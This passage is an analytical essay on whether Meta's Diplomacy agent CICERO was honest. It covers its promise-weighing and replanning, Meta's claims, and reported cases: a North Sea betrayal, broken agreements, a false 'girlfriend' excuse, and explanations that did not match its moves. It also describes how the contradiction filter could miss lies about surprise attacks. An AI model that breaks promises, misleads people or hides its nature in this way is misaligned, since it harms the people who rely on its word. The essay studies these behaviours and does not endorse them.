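The formula has no separate term for promises, and it penalizes any unusual move, whether or not CICERO has promised anything. A promise matters only as far as it changes the imitation model's predictions. Suppose that, before CICERO offered support, the model had given the supporting orders a probability of 0.2 and the stab 0.03. The stab would then have needed a gain of about 0.6 points. The promise raised the required gain to 1.2 points, so it accounts for only half of that amount. In positions where human players often betray such promises, the imitation model should have learned to predict this, and the required gain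 would be lower.

Brown and colleagues say that the small λ made CICERO prefer orders that fitted the conversation when several options had similar value, so a promise was in effect a tie-breaker. Promises counted for more on the first turn, when the researchers multiplied the λ values by ten to match the variety of openings that people play. If they also did this for CICERO's own choice, as their description suggests, the stab in the example would have to gain 12 points on that turn.

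A promise could also affect which actions CICERO considered. A player with several units has far too many possible actions to check, so the planner kept only 35 for each player. It collected up to 60 candidates, half from the imitation model and half from a model that ignored messages, and kept those that the imitation model rated most likely. If a promise made the imitation model rate a stab as very unlikely, the planner could therefore leave the stab out, and CICERO would then keep the promise without calculating what the stab was worth.

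CICERO's λ of 0.003 was lower than most of the values it used for other players, so the conversation constrained its moves less than it predicted for most of them. If another player had the same choice, with the same probabilities and a gain of 1.2 points, four of the six λ values would make keeping the promise at least 17 times as likely as the stab. CICERO would therefore predict that most types of player would keep a promise at the gain where it would start to break its own.

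Bakhtin and colleagues explain in the CICERO paper that this difference let the agent depart from the most typical human move when that move was poor, while still using the conversation to predict how others would coordinate. Diplodocus had used the same approach. In its calculations, opponents didn't know which type of player it was, just as people in an anonymous game don't know how closely a stranger follows convention. This is a sensible way to win games, but it also means CICERO's plans could benefit from other players expecting it to be more predictable than it was.

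### A new plan after every message

CICERO recomputed its plan every time it sent or received a message, and played the most recent plan when the turn ended. It sent and received an average of 292 messages per game, of which about 160 were incoming. A game lasted at most 16 negotiation turns, so CICERO received about ten messages per turn, any of which could change its plan.

Suppose again that CICERO is France, using invented numbers. Early in the turn, it estimates that supporting England is worth 17.0 points and stabbing England 17.5. The difference is less than 1.2 points, so CICERO plans to support England and promises to do so. Two minutes later, Italy writes that it will leave Marseilles alone. CICERO no longer needs to guard its southern coast, so the value of the stab rises to 19.0 points. The difference is now 2.0 points, and CICERO plans to take Belgium instead. CICERO can therefore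 break a promise that matched its plan when it made it, because it later changed its plan and not because it premeditated the deception.

CICERO had no rule requiring it to tell England about the new plan. The old promise stayed in the conversation and continued to influence the anchor policy, but the planner had no list of commitments to check. If CICERO wrote to England again, its value filter tended to remove drafts that would reveal the attack.

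CICERO's plans could also change by chance. To save time in the five-minute turns, it reused its plan for several outgoing messages if nobody had written to it in the meantime. After its first message of the turn, it updated its list of candidate actions instead of building a new one. It sampled ten more actions for itself and for each player who had written since, so a stab missing from the first list could appear later.

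CICERO's conversations ran on separate machines from the one that chose its final orders. Planning involved random sampling, so two machines could reach different plans when two options were almost equally good. CICERO might then promise one plan and play the other, even if it had learned nothing new. Brown and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

Much of this replanning probably helped CICERO cooperate. Brown and colleagues compared the orders CICERO played in its league games with those it would have given at the start of each turn, before anyone had sent a message. They counted how often CICERO supported another player's move, or another player supported CICERO's, and the supported move actually took place. Conversation raised this number from 2.1 to 2.6 per game. The human players in the same games averaged 3.5.

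### No estimate of lost trust

Before betraying another player, a human will usually consider how the victim will behave for the rest of the game. CICERO's planner only partly accounted for this. Bakhtin and colleagues write that CICERO reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn's actions, and didn't model how its messages might affect its relationships over the rest of the game.

The gap comes from the value function, which estimated the final score from the board and recent orders and did not take messages as input. For example, France might attack Belgium from the same position in two games, after promising England support in the first and saying nothing in the second. If all the orders were the same, the value function would give both games the same estimate, even though England would have more reason to distrust France in the first.

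The planner took some account of retaliation. The designers trained the value function on self-play games anchored to human behaviour, so it could learn that players often strike back at a neighbour who attacks them. But it couldn't learn how much more they do so after a broken promise. u(*a*) therefore left out that extra harm, and the penalty for unusual orders was too small to make up for it if the loss of trust was serious.

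On the next turn, the imitation model's input would include England's angry reply, and the model could predict that England would be hostile. CICERO could then adapt, but only after the stab. The model's input was limited to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), some of which went to describing the board and recent orders. In a long game, an old promise could drop out of the input and stop affecting CICERO's choice.

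Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that modelling long-term relationships might allow an agent to use dialogue more strategically. Such an agent could keep a promise even when breaking it would gain a supply centre, because the alliance was worth more. It could also keep a series of promises that required little sacrifice, to make a later betrayal more effective.

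## What did Meta claim about CICERO's honesty, and what did the transcripts show?

Meta's researchers knew that CICERO could break a promise when its plan changed, but they publicly presented it as an honest player. Some made much stronger claims than others. In 2023, outside researchers read transcripts of its games and reported a planned betrayal, broken agreements and a false claim to have a girlfriend.

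### Forty games against people who didn't know

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, CICERO played 40 games against 82 different people in an online league on webDiplomacy.net. Bakhtin and colleagues report that CICERO's mean score was 25.8% and its opponents' was 12.4%. The seven scores in a game add up to 100%, so CICERO's mean determines its opponents' mean. CICERO scored about 1.8 times an equal share, which would be 14.3%.

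CICERO also ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. It placed second among the 19 participants who played at least five games, which is probably better evidence of its strength because luck matters a lot over two or three games. It came first in the league's eight-game tournament, which had 21 participants and ranked them by the average of their best three games.

CICERO's opponents did not know they were playing against an AI. The website tells its users that it has taken part in AI research and that some game modes include AI agents, but the researchers didn't tell players that CICERO was in their game. They told everyone at the end of the research, so someone who played CICERO in August could have waited nearly two months to find out.

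In Popular Science's *Meta's new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world*, Noam Brown, one of the researchers, described an earlier experiment without messages. Players knew that each game contained one bot, and they tried to identify and eliminate it. That bot passed as human, but the team didn't expect CICERO to do so if people started questioning it in English.

This is a reasonable way to test playing strength fairly, but it also meant that all 82 opponents had a false belief about who they were negotiating with, whether or not CICERO was honest about its orders. None of their messages during the games suggested that they had noticed, although one player wrote in a chat after a game that one of CICERO's accounts might be a bot. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that time pressure helped hide CICERO's mistakes and that people make similar ones.

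Players couldn't see each other's usernames during a game, so a player CICERO had betrayed in one game had no easy way to recognise it in the next. Breaking a promise could therefore reduce other players' trust in it only until that game ended.

### What the team claimed

Meta's best-known claim is in the CICERO paper, where Bakhtin and colleagues write that dishonesty is common in Diplomacy, but that they reached human-level play while controlling CICERO's dialogue "to be largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". "Largely" is a claim about frequency, but they don't report what share of CICERO's messages were honest. The closest figure they give is that experts rated 92.86% of drafts consistent with the plan, and a consistent message could still mislead.

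Mike Lewis, another of the researchers, went further in an online post. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, an essay written a month after Meta's announcement, quotes him as saying that CICERO was "designed to never intentionally backstab" and that "all its messages correspond to actions it currently plans to take". He added that "sometimes it changes its mind".

Lewis seems to have used "backstab" more narrowly than players use "stab". If CICERO promised England support, then changed its plan and attacked, players would call that a stab, but Lewis would not call it intentional backstabbing. He also overstated his claim by saying "all", because the team's own tests had found contradictions that the filter missed.

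Meta's publicity included fewer caveats. The same essay notes that the company's promotional video implied CICERO was "fundamentally honest and fundamentally collaborative", and Meta's website presented honesty as one of CICERO's strengths as a player.

Brown was more careful. He told Popular Science that "deception exists on a spectrum" and that the team was filtering out "the most extreme forms" because they didn't help. He also said that in some situations the bot would "strategically leave out information". In the magazine's example, CICERO plans an attack and talks to the victim without mentioning it. This accurately describes what the value filter encouraged.

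Popular Science also reported that early versions of CICERO were more openly deceptive and played badly, and that they did much better once the researchers added filters to make them lie less. This is the reporter's paraphrase, and the article gives no figures. Adam Lerer, another member of the team, similarly wrote that they "abandoned" deception partly because CICERO "wasn't very good at reasoning about the long-term cost of lying". *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes his comment but is unsure whether it meant that the team had at first tried to make CICERO deceptive.

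Lerer's explanation fits CICERO's value function, which ignored messages. But it gives a practical reason for honesty that would not apply to an agent that could accurately estimate how much lying would hurt it.

Andrew Goff, a three-time Diplomacy world champion who worked on the project, was the most enthusiastic about CICERO's honesty. He told Vice that it "performs better when it doesn't lie". He said it tended not to volunteer information, but "if you asked it a specific question it would usually give an honest answer". If that is right, England could often have protected itself by asking France whether it was about to attack. The team didn't publish a test of this.

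Goff also told Vice that CICERO performed better as it became more truthful, even though it also became more likely to warn its victims of an attack. The claim about warnings is hard to reconcile with the value filter, which tended to remove them. Meta also never published a comparison, in games against people, between CICERO and a version that lied more, so the claim that honesty made it stronger depends on the team's own account of its development.

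Goff wrote only that backstabbing "tends to get devalued" by CICERO, which suggests that it still sometimes attacked its allies. *Meta's new AI can deceive and beat humans* (Pradeep, 2022) quotes him as saying that CICERO was "ruthless in executing its strategy", but not in a way that annoyed other players.

Some journalists and outside commentators dropped the qualifications. Vice wrote that CICERO "does not lie" and called it "totally honest". The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* called it "almost entirely honest" and said that, unlike human players, it did not go back on its deals. Nobody on the team appears to have made that last claim, and Lewis's remark about CICERO changing its mind implies the opposite.

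These claims differ in how much evidence it would take to refute them:

| Claim | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|
| CICERO was "largely honest" (the paper) | A count showing that a large share of its messages were dishonest |
| All its messages matched its current plan (Lewis) | One message that contradicted the plan behind it |
| The filters removed the most extreme deception (Brown) | Outright lies that regularly reached other players |
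| It usually answered specific questions honestly (Goff) | A count showing that false answers were common |
| It did not go back on its deals (The Conversation) | One agreement that it broke |

### How outside researchers came to read the transcripts

Peter Park, an MIT postdoctoral fellow who studies existential risks from AI, told Courthouse News that the phrase "largely honest and helpful" had struck him as "suspiciously rosy and overconfident". He reasoned that an agent that finished in the top 10% was unlikely to be honest, because betraying an ally at the right moment is a big advantage in Diplomacy. Goff believes the best players learn to avoid lying, so in his view a high rank is no reason for suspicion. CICERO's results fit both views, but Meta had released data from the games, so Park could check what CICERO had written.

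*AI Deception*, by Park, Goldstein and three colleagues, surveys deception in many AI systems and uses CICERO as its first detailed example. It appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in the journal *Patterns* in May 2024.

The preprint defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve something other than the truth. The definition deliberately leaves open whether an AI system has beliefs or goals. But the preprint's most serious charge against CICERO, "premeditated deception", needs more evidence than a charge of deception under this definition, because it depends on what CICERO intended.

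Park and colleagues divide an honest commitment into two parts: the speaker must mean it when making it, and must then keep it. Meta's design dealt mainly with the first part. A broken agreement would therefore refute The Conversation's claim, but refuting Lewis's required a promise that was already false when CICERO made it.

Meta trained only CICERO's intent model on a "truthful" subset of the data. CICERO's critics are slightly wrong to say that Meta trained CICERO as a whole on that subset, so it had less training in honesty than they thought.

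### The North Sea

The case that Park and colleagues present as premeditated deception comes from game 438141, in which CICERO played France against human players. They describe three steps:

1. CICERO and Germany agree to invade the North Sea.
2. CICERO tells England that it will defend England if anyone invades the North Sea.
3. Once England is convinced, CICERO tells Germany that they are ready to attack, and that England thinks it has French support.

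The North Sea borders London and Edinburgh, both supply centres, so a hostile fleet there seriously threatens England. A false promise of support makes the threat worse, because England may send its own units elsewhere.

Park and colleagues argue that CICERO can't simply have changed its mind, because it made its promise to England only after planning the attack with Germany. The order of the messages is suspicious, and most people would take it as proof of premeditation if a human had sent them. But CICERO made a new plan after every message, so the messages alone can't show whether it was planning to break the promise when it wrote to England.

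The message to Germany counts against Meta's claim of honesty whether or not CICERO meant its promise to England. By then, CICERO was writing to Germany about England's false belief, which Germany was going to exploit. Even if CICERO had meant the promise and then changed its mind, it left England relying on support it no longer planned to give. In a human player, that would be at least a misleading omission.

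In their summary, Park and colleagues go further, saying that CICERO planned in advance to build a fake alliance so that its victim would leave themselves undefended. The three steps are consistent with this, but they do not show why CICERO formed the alliance.

CICERO won game 438141 easily, finishing with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. Park and colleagues write that its repeated deception helped it win. That is plausible, but a single game can't show how CICERO would have done if it had kept its word.

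### Two broken agreements

The second case comes from the same game. CICERO agreed with England to create a demilitarized zone, then quickly proposed to Germany that they attack England instead. Park and colleagues call this a betrayal but don't claim that CICERO planned it from the start. They rely on the message to Germany and don't describe the orders CICERO then gave. The message shows that CICERO was prepared to abandon the agreement, but only its orders could show whether and when it did.

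Park and colleagues cite a 2022 source by Belfield for another betrayal. CICERO, playing Austria, had a non-aggression agreement with the human playing Russia but attacked Russia anyway. When the player asked why, CICERO replied, "I thought you would take the guaranteed gains in Turkey and stab me."

If this explanation is true, the attack was a pre-emptive strike, and CICERO may have meant the agreement when it made it. But there is little reason to trust the explanation, because intents contained orders but not the reasons for them. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that this limited CICERO's ability to explain its actions. The language model could only write the kind of explanation a human might give in that position. The planner might well have predicted a Russian attack, but it might equally have found attacking Russia was worth a point or two more than keeping the peace.

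*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* describes another game in which CICERO's explanation didn't match the board. Playing as Turkey, CICERO told a human player that it would move a fleet into the Black Sea to support that player's move into Romania. But its unit in Bulgaria was already supporting the same move that turn, as CICERO had confirmed. The essay suggests that the fleet may have been there to threaten the human player, though the game ended soon afterwards without an attack. CICERO was honest about where its fleet was going, and its message would have passed any check against its planned orders, but the reason it gave was false or confused.

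Meta treated CICERO's explanations as a strength. According to Vice, a company video claimed that CICERO apologised for its more aggressive moves and explained the tactics behind them, which helped it stay on good terms with other players. If those explanations didn't come from its planner, CICERO was regaining players' goodwill with reasons that may have had nothing to do with its decisions.

### The girlfriend

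The last case involves a claim CICERO made about itself rather than about its orders. Its infrastructure went down for ten minutes during a game, and when CICERO came back, a human player asked where it had been. It answered, "I am on the phone with my gf." Park and colleagues call this a bald-faced lie. Their source for the exchange is Emily Dinan, a member of the CICERO team.

The statement was obviously false, but it is less clear that CICERO took it to be false, as a liar would. The language model was trained on millions of messages between people, who give excuses like this when they disappear for ten minutes. An intent could not include facts about CICERO itself, so the model had no true answer to draw on. The team's list of blocked words, meant partly to stop such inventions, didn't catch this one.

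Park and colleagues suggest that the excuse may have helped CICERO by making the other player trust it more, as a human with a girlfriend, but they don't show that it did. The excuse could work only because the researchers hadn't told players that there was an AI in their game.

### What a few selected cases can support

Park and colleagues say they found "numerous examples" of deception that Meta's paper had not reported. They describe four in detail, two from a single game and two taken from other people's publications. They don't say how many games they read, how many promises CICERO made or what share it broke.

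Even a long list of CICERO's lies would be hard to interpret without knowing how many messages it sent and how often human players lie. CICERO sent 5,277 messages in its league games. The human players in *It Takes Two to Lie* marked 4.9% of their messages as lies, and at that rate CICERO would have told about 260 lies. If it had lied only a fifth as often as those players, a reader of the transcripts could still have found around 50. The comparison is rough because the two sets of games used different formats, but it shows how critics could find many lies by an agent that was still more honest than its opponents.

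The cases refute the claim that CICERO never went back on a deal. They may also refute Lewis's claim, if the promise about the North Sea was false when CICERO made it. But they can't show how often CICERO was dishonest, so they neither refute "largely honest" nor support the preprint's statement that CICERO "systematically betrayed its allies". Park later made a stronger claim, telling Courthouse News that CICERO had become "a master of deception".

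Meta also relied on selected examples, both in its videos and in its paper, where the successful negotiations came from test games against the paper's own authors. By the time *Patterns* published the survey, neither side had reported how often CICERO broke its promises compared with the people it played, although the released transcripts made such a count possible.

### Meta's reply

Meta responded to the *Patterns* paper in a statement to Agence France-Presse, which the Taipei Times (2024) printed. Meta said that CICERO was "purely a research project", that the researchers had trained its models solely to play Diplomacy, and that it had no plans to use the research or its lessons in products. It did not contest the paper's claim about CICERO's deceptions.

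In its reported statement, Meta played down how much CICERO's behaviour matters outside the game. Meta didn't admit to premeditated deception by declining to argue with journalists, and it didn't discuss any of the individual cases. It also neither defended nor withdrew the description "largely honest and helpful".

In 2022 Meta had been more eager to talk about uses beyond Diplomacy. Meta (2022) introduced CICERO as a step towards agents that can use language to negotiate, persuade and work with people. Brown told Popular Science that CICERO's techniques were "quite general", and that he could imagine other engineers using them to build better personal assistants and chatbots.

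## Did CICERO plan to deceive, or did it change its mind?

The published messages in the North Sea case don't show whether CICERO planned to deceive England or changed its mind, because they don't include the orders it was planning when it promised its support. CICERO is unlikely to have planned a trick that took several messages to carry out, because no part of it could plan one.

### The North Sea messages one by one

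Park and colleagues print only some of the game's messages, so other messages may have come between the three steps they describe. In the opening message, CICERO only asks Germany which of them should advance on the North Sea. The question suggests that CICERO was considering an attack, but it doesn't commit France to anything, and it is consistent with an intent in which either country moved to the North Sea.

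The promise to England sounds conditional, but Diplomacy players can't wait for an invasion before responding, because all orders take effect at once. To keep the promise that turn, CICERO had to order the support in advance. Its planned orders when it made the promise therefore either included the support or didn't. This doesn't apply if the promise was about a later turn, because CICERO's planner didn't choose orders for later turns.

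The last message, about what England believes, is good evidence that CICERO's plan was hostile by then, but weaker evidence about its plan when it made the promise to England. The message looks the worst because CICERO seems to be keeping track of a belief it had planted, but there is a simpler way to produce such a sentence. The language model's input included CICERO's conversations with all six players, so it could draw on the promise when it wrote to Germany. The model had also learned from millions of human messages, and human conspirators often assure each other that the victim suspects nothing.

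Four explanations fit these messages, and each would leave different traces in CICERO's logs:

| Explanation | CICERO's planned orders when it made the promise | What else the logs would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Plan to deceive | No support for England | CICERO selected the promise because it would leave England exposed |
| Changed plan | Support for England | Different orders by the time of the last message to Germany |
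| Mistake | No support for England | The language model strayed from the plan and the filters missed it |
| Stock phrase | Either | Over many messages, promises of support were about as common without a matching plan as with one |

### A plan to deceive

Park and colleagues make two claims about the promise, the more modest being that CICERO never intended to keep it. A single log entry could confirm this if the intent behind the promise included no support for England.

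"AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions" claims that CICERO built a fake alliance to leave its victim undefended, which is hard to reconcile with CICERO's design. The planner chose orders for the current turn, not messages, so it had no way to represent a scheme such as "reassure England, then tell Germany to attack".

Of CICERO's parts, the value filter came closest to such scheming. Bakhtin and colleagues describe it as choosing messages that "influence the partner's policy to be beneficial to the agent". But it considered one message to one player at a time, and it removed only the worst drafts. To support the claim about a fake alliance, the logs would have to show that the filter applied to this message and removed more honest drafts because they would have put England on its guard. Even that would fall far short of a plot involving two countries.

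A commenter in *Meta AI announces Cicero*, a November 2022 thread on the forum LessWrong, suggested that CICERO could deceive people without any part of it being designed to, because "honesty is a system-level property, not a part-level property". CICERO might choose between two equally honest messages, and its choice might happen to set up a profitable betrayal. The commenter thought training could have led CICERO's value estimates to favour such messages, but was unsure because the planning method was so complicated.

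That route doesn't work, because the value function took no messages as input and so couldn't learn which statements help later. But the value filter could still favour a message that left a neighbour exposed, and the planner could then calculate that attacking the neighbour had become worthwhile. The neighbour would have lost out by trusting CICERO, even if every message matched its plan at the time.

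### A plan that changed

If CICERO changed its mind, the intent behind the promise would contain an order to support England, and the intent behind the last message would not. On this explanation, if CICERO already planned to help Germany into the North Sea when it asked its opening question, its plan must have changed twice, first in England's favour and then back. If it was only exploring the idea, one change is enough.

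The planning formula shows how a change in England's favour could happen. CICERO "agreed" to support England, which suggests that England had asked. A request like this makes support a more natural thing for a human to order, so the anchor policy gives it a higher probability. Suppose the probability rises from 2% to 50% (these numbers are invented). The score for supporting England then rises by

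0.003 × ln(0.50 / 0.02) ≈ 0.010

or about one point on the 100-point scale. If the attack had been ahead by less than that, CICERO would switch to supporting England and would say so honestly.

Changing back is harder to explain, because CICERO's own promise was now part of the conversation and made the anchor policy favour support even more. Something had to outweigh that, such as an eager reply from Germany or news from a third player, which anyone with the full transcript can look for. If CICERO received nothing relevant between the promise and the last message to Germany, a change of mind is less likely, although random sampling in the planner could still have caused one.

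Another possibility is that CICERO had conflicting plans at the same time, because its conversations ran on separate machines that could plan differently. The machine writing to England might have planned to support England while the one writing to Germany planned to attack England. Each message would then match the plan behind it, without any change of mind. In the logs, the plans would differ by recipient rather than change over time. This has no close human equivalent, and neither "lie" nor "change of mind" describes it well.

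### A mistake that passed the filters

CICERO may instead have planned all along to attack, with the language model writing one friendly message that contradicted the plan. This explanation requires only one error. It also easily explains the last message, because CICERO would still have been planning to attack and the promise was in the conversation.

The intents alone can't show whether CICERO made a mistake or planned to deceive, because in both cases it promises support that isn't in its planned orders. To tell which happened, researchers would also need the drafts that CICERO discarded and the scores its filters gave them. If one draft in eight offered England support, the offer was probably a stray error. If nearly all of them did, the language model had probably learned from people to cover an attack with friendly words, despite the relabelling that was supposed to prevent this.

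The filter for contradictions may have been weakest in just this kind of case. Bakhtin and colleagues set its threshold at −0.005. If this was a simple difference between the probabilities of the planned orders with and without the draft, as their description suggests, the filter had a blind spot:

- Suppose the prediction model gives the planned attack a 10% chance, and a false promise cuts this to 2%. The fall is 0.08, so CICERO discards the draft.
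- Suppose the attack is so surprising that the model gives it only a 0.3% chance to begin with. A false promise can't lower this by more than 0.003, so the draft passes however blatant the lie is.

The model predicted orders for all of CICERO's units together, so its starting probabilities were probably often low when CICERO had many units. The filter would then have caught lies about predictable moves but missed lies about surprise attacks, which matter most to the victim.

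By the rough estimate given earlier, only 1% to 3% of CICERO's messages contradicted its plan. That low rate is weak evidence against a mistake in this exchange, because Park and colleagues chose the exchange for looking deceptive, and a search for deceptive-looking messages will tend to find the rare errors.

### Promises as stock phrases

In the same 2022 thread, one reader pointed to a video in which CICERO, playing Austria, promised Russia that it would keep Galicia demilitarized. Less than a minute later in the video, it moved an army there. Another commenter argued that the message was never a commitment: "It's just the phrase players that are most likely to win use". In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), the researcher Jonathan May similarly said that CICERO's messages were "things a Diplomacy player has said before" and didn't reflect what it was doing.

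Some details of CICERO's design support this. Its language model imitated players with ratings in roughly the top 20%. To improve its style, the researchers also added sample messages by Diplomacy experts to its input before it wrote its first message of a game. In one of the samples that Bakhtin and colleagues published, Austria tells Germany that it is happy to keep Tyrolia and Bohemia as DMZs. Offers of a DMZ therefore appeared both in the human games CICERO learned from and in the sample messages.

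Someone replied in the thread that the stock-phrase account was incorrect, because the language model had learned to connect its words to orders. They added that CICERO was, if anything, too likely to reveal its plans to its enemies.

The evidence mostly favours the reply. In the expert ratings, adding intents to a model that already had the board and the conversation more than halved the contradictions. Adding intents would have made little difference if CICERO's promises had been empty phrases. May's description is therefore too sweeping for orders in the current turn, but it better fits promises about later turns, CICERO's excuses and its explanations of its own moves.

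Still, the commenter had noticed a problem that the reply didn't address. When a person says "I will support you", they report a plan and also commit to it. CICERO's training connected the words to a plan, but nothing in CICERO corresponded to the commitment. Its promise worked more like a forecast, correct on the latest information and open to revision at any time, but England had no reason to read it that way.

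### What the order of events proves

Park and colleagues argue that CICERO's attack plan came before its promise. That order rules out the most common innocent explanation, in which a player makes a sincere promise and then gets a better offer. CICERO was discussing the North Sea with Germany before it promised England anything.

However, the argument works only if the plan with Germany was still in place when CICERO wrote to England, which is the point in dispute. This would be a safe assumption about a human player, since people don't usually drop a plan and adopt it again within a few minutes. But CICERO recalculated its orders after every message, so the assumption needs evidence.

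The argument also assumes that CICERO's messages to Germany were sincere and its promise to England was false. The early messages don't show which neighbour CICERO was misleading, because it might have been planning to support England while it sounded out Germany. The last message makes a plan to support England less likely. CICERO's final orders would show whose side it took, but not what it had planned when it made the promise.

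Lewis's defence, that the plan sometimes changed between messages, accurately describes how CICERO worked. Bakhtin and colleagues had described the constant replanning in their published design before Park and colleagues made their accusation, so nobody invented it as an excuse. The defence also offers a natural explanation for the broken promise about Galicia.

This defence, however, works only if the promise to England matched CICERO's plan. The designers intended CICERO's messages to match its plans, but their own tests showed that they sometimes did not. Without the logs, one could also use this defence to excuse any broken promise, because CICERO could always have changed its plan. Park and colleagues infer what the missing log entry would show from the order of the messages, while Lewis infers it from the design.

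### Two definitions and one transcript

Part of the dispute would remain even if the logs were public, because the two sides mean different things by deception. Park and colleagues define it by the false beliefs a system causes, not by what the system intends. To judge risk, they ask whether people would call the behaviour deceptive if a human did it. Lewis's claim is about whether each message matches CICERO's plan at the time it sends the message.

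Suppose the logs showed the following (the plans are invented):

| Message | CICERO's plan at the time | Does the message match? |
|---|---|---|
| Asks Germany who should advance | Support Germany into the North Sea | Yes |
| Promises England support | Support England in the North Sea | Yes |
| Tells Germany to move in | Support Germany into the North Sea | Yes |

Lewis would be right about this exchange, because all three messages match. Park and colleagues could also be right to call it deceptive. England ends up with a false belief, CICERO benefits from it, and most people would call a human who did this deceitful.

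In a summary on the Alignment Forum, Park, Goldstein and colleagues wrote that the game logs show CICERO "has learned to systematically deceive other players". Their definition of deception requires a systematic pattern, so they would need more than one exchange to satisfy it. Their statement that CICERO never intended to keep its promise would be false in this example.

If CICERO did not plan to support England when it made the promise, Lewis's claim that all its messages matched its plans would be false. The charge of premeditated deception would then be much stronger, although the language model could still have made a mistake.

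Wongkamjan and colleagues use a third definition of deception, "saying something to alter another's belief". Taken literally, this would include telling someone the truth, but in practice they narrow it by comparing messages with the speaker's actions. Their method needs no access to a player's plans, so it works for both humans and CICERO, but it can't distinguish a lie from a change of mind.

England is equally exposed under either definition, but the choice matters more to anyone trying to repair CICERO. If the promise contradicted the plan, CICERO needed a better filter. If the plan changed later, even a perfect filter would have made no difference, and CICERO needed a way to remember its promises and weigh the consequences of breaking them.

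### A promise that lasts for one message

A later essay on LessWrong accepts that CICERO's plan could have changed between every pair of messages, but calls this a hair-splitting defense. The essay compares two people who let down a prospective housemate, of whom only the first is a clear case of deception. The first has already signed for another flat and pretends otherwise to avoid an awkward conversation. The second sincerely agrees to share, then gets a dream job in another city and pulls out.

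CICERO's defenders compare it to the person with the new job. The essay objects that a person's intentions normally last for some time and change only when something important happens. An agent that may revise its plan every few seconds hardly has intentions in the ordinary sense, so matching its words to its current plan is too weak a standard to call honesty.

The essay also argues that, after a change of mind, someone who takes the job and tells the housemate immediately has behaved much better than someone who says nothing for weeks. It therefore rejects Park and colleagues' requirement that an honest commitment always be kept. People can withdraw from a commitment honestly if they give fair warning, but according to the essay, CICERO never gave any.

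The case against calling CICERO honest is convincing. A promise is useful because the listener can expect the speaker to keep it even when a slightly better option comes along. CICERO would drop a promise for a gain of about one point, so even its sincere promises seemed more reliable than they were. Its opponents thought they were dealing with a person and had no way to correct for this.

The case that CICERO lied is weaker if it made its promises sincerely and then changed its mind. We usually call someone who keeps doing that unreliable, not a liar. The essay instead judges CICERO by whether its messages and moves look strategically deceptive and harm another player, and concludes that it lied a great deal. By that standard, most broken promises that benefit the person who breaks them would count as lies, including a housemate's promise broken because of a new job with higher pay.

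There is little sign that CICERO "gamed" the rule against backstabbing, as the essay also claims it did. Gaming a rule normally means that training rewarded a system for finding gaps in it. The gap in this rule was in the design from the start: a promise could be true when sent but no longer hold a minute later. Training could not have taught CICERO to find that gap, because its language model learned by imitating people and its value function learned from games without messages.

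### Could the released data settle it?

Meta released CICERO's code, trained models and game records. ALLAN-DIP's *Diplomacy Cicero and Diplodocus*, a copy of the code on GitHub, has a folder of game files that includes conversations only with players who agreed to their release. Its documentation doesn't mention intents for individual messages. Bakhtin and colleagues also deposited a 52.7 MB archive of the data behind their paper's figures and tables, and its description doesn't mention intents either. *Human-level Full-Press Diplomacy (some bare facts)*, a forum summary from the day of Meta's announcement, quotes the company's offer to let researchers apply for access to data. Park and colleagues report no intents for the North Sea messages.

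Even if nobody kept the original intents, researchers could try to reconstruct them. They could restore the position and the conversations from just before the promise to England, then run CICERO's planner many times. If the planner almost never chose to support England, the claim that CICERO changed its mind would be hard to defend. If it chose support in half of the runs, the promise could easily have been sincere.

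A reconstruction like this would be imperfect. Some of the other players may not have agreed to release their conversations, and those messages would have influenced CICERO's plan. The original timing also affected which messages each machine had received. But the conversations with England and Germany matter most, and Park and colleagues were able to print messages from both.

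## How often did CICERO break its word, compared with human players?

CICERO broke specific promises about half as often per message as human players did, according to *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. For the paper, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 new games in which CICERO played with people, then compared each player's promises with their orders. But CICERO sent about twice as many messages as a human, so it broke almost as many promises over a whole game. The count covers only promises of particular orders, which leaves out many of the ways to deceive someone in Diplomacy.

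### Games with the bots announced

The researchers recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Each game had two to four human players, and CICERO filled the remaining seats. Over the 24 games, humans held 69 seats and CICERO held 99. A game usually ended after 14 movement turns. Players had ten minutes to negotiate in each of these turns, twice as long as in Meta's league. They exchanged 27,665 messages, of which CICERO sent 20,270.

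Unlike Meta, Wongkamjan and colleagues told the players before each game that some of the powers were bots, and asked them to guess which ones.

Before each round of talks, the humans entered the orders they were considering, and the researchers logged CICERO's intent. The humans then labelled every message they sent as a truth, a lie or neutral, and every message they received as a truth or a lie. CICERO did not label messages, so the study has no count of its deliberate lies to compare with the humans' count.

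### Turning messages into orders

To check thousands of promises, the researchers needed software that could identify which order an English message referred to. They used abstract meaning representation (AMR), a notation for recording who does what to whom in a sentence. Annotators translated 8,878 utterances from human games into AMR, with extra vocabulary for Diplomacy terms such as "demilitarize".

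Almost half of the utterances (4,412) contained nothing about moves, such as "Lemme think about your idea". Only 598 contained complete information. Most of the others left out a detail that the players could see on the map. In one example, England offered to support Germany in Sweden without naming a unit, and the annotators had to work out that England meant its fleet in Norway.

The researchers trained a language model on these translations. It did better when the input identified the sender and recipient and used full names instead of pronouns and abbreviations. The finished parser scored 66.6 out of 100 on a standard measure of overlap with human annotations, up from 22.8 before any training on Diplomacy, but it still made many mistakes.

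The test for a broken commitment is simple once the parser has extracted an order:

BC(*m*, *F*) = 1 if *m* ∉ *F*, and 0 if *m* ∈ *F*

Here *m* is an order that a player commits to in a message, and *F* is the set of orders that player finally submits. Agreeing to someone else's proposal counts as a commitment. If France tells England "Burgundy will support you into Ruhr" and then orders Burgundy to attack Belgium, the promised order is missing from *F*, so the result is 1.

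The speaker's plan doesn't appear in this formula, so a premeditated deception, a change of mind and a mistyped order all count the same. The researchers used the recorded plans only to measure persuasion:

Per(*P*, *m*, *F*) = 1 if *m* ∈ *F* and *m* ∉ *P*, and 0 otherwise

In this formula, *m* is an order that one player suggests to another, *P* is the listener's plan before the talks, and *F* is the listener's final orders. If France planned to hold in Burgundy, England asked for support into Ruhr and France then ordered it, England persuaded France. (France may have had some other reason for the change, but it would still count.)

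### The broken promises

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
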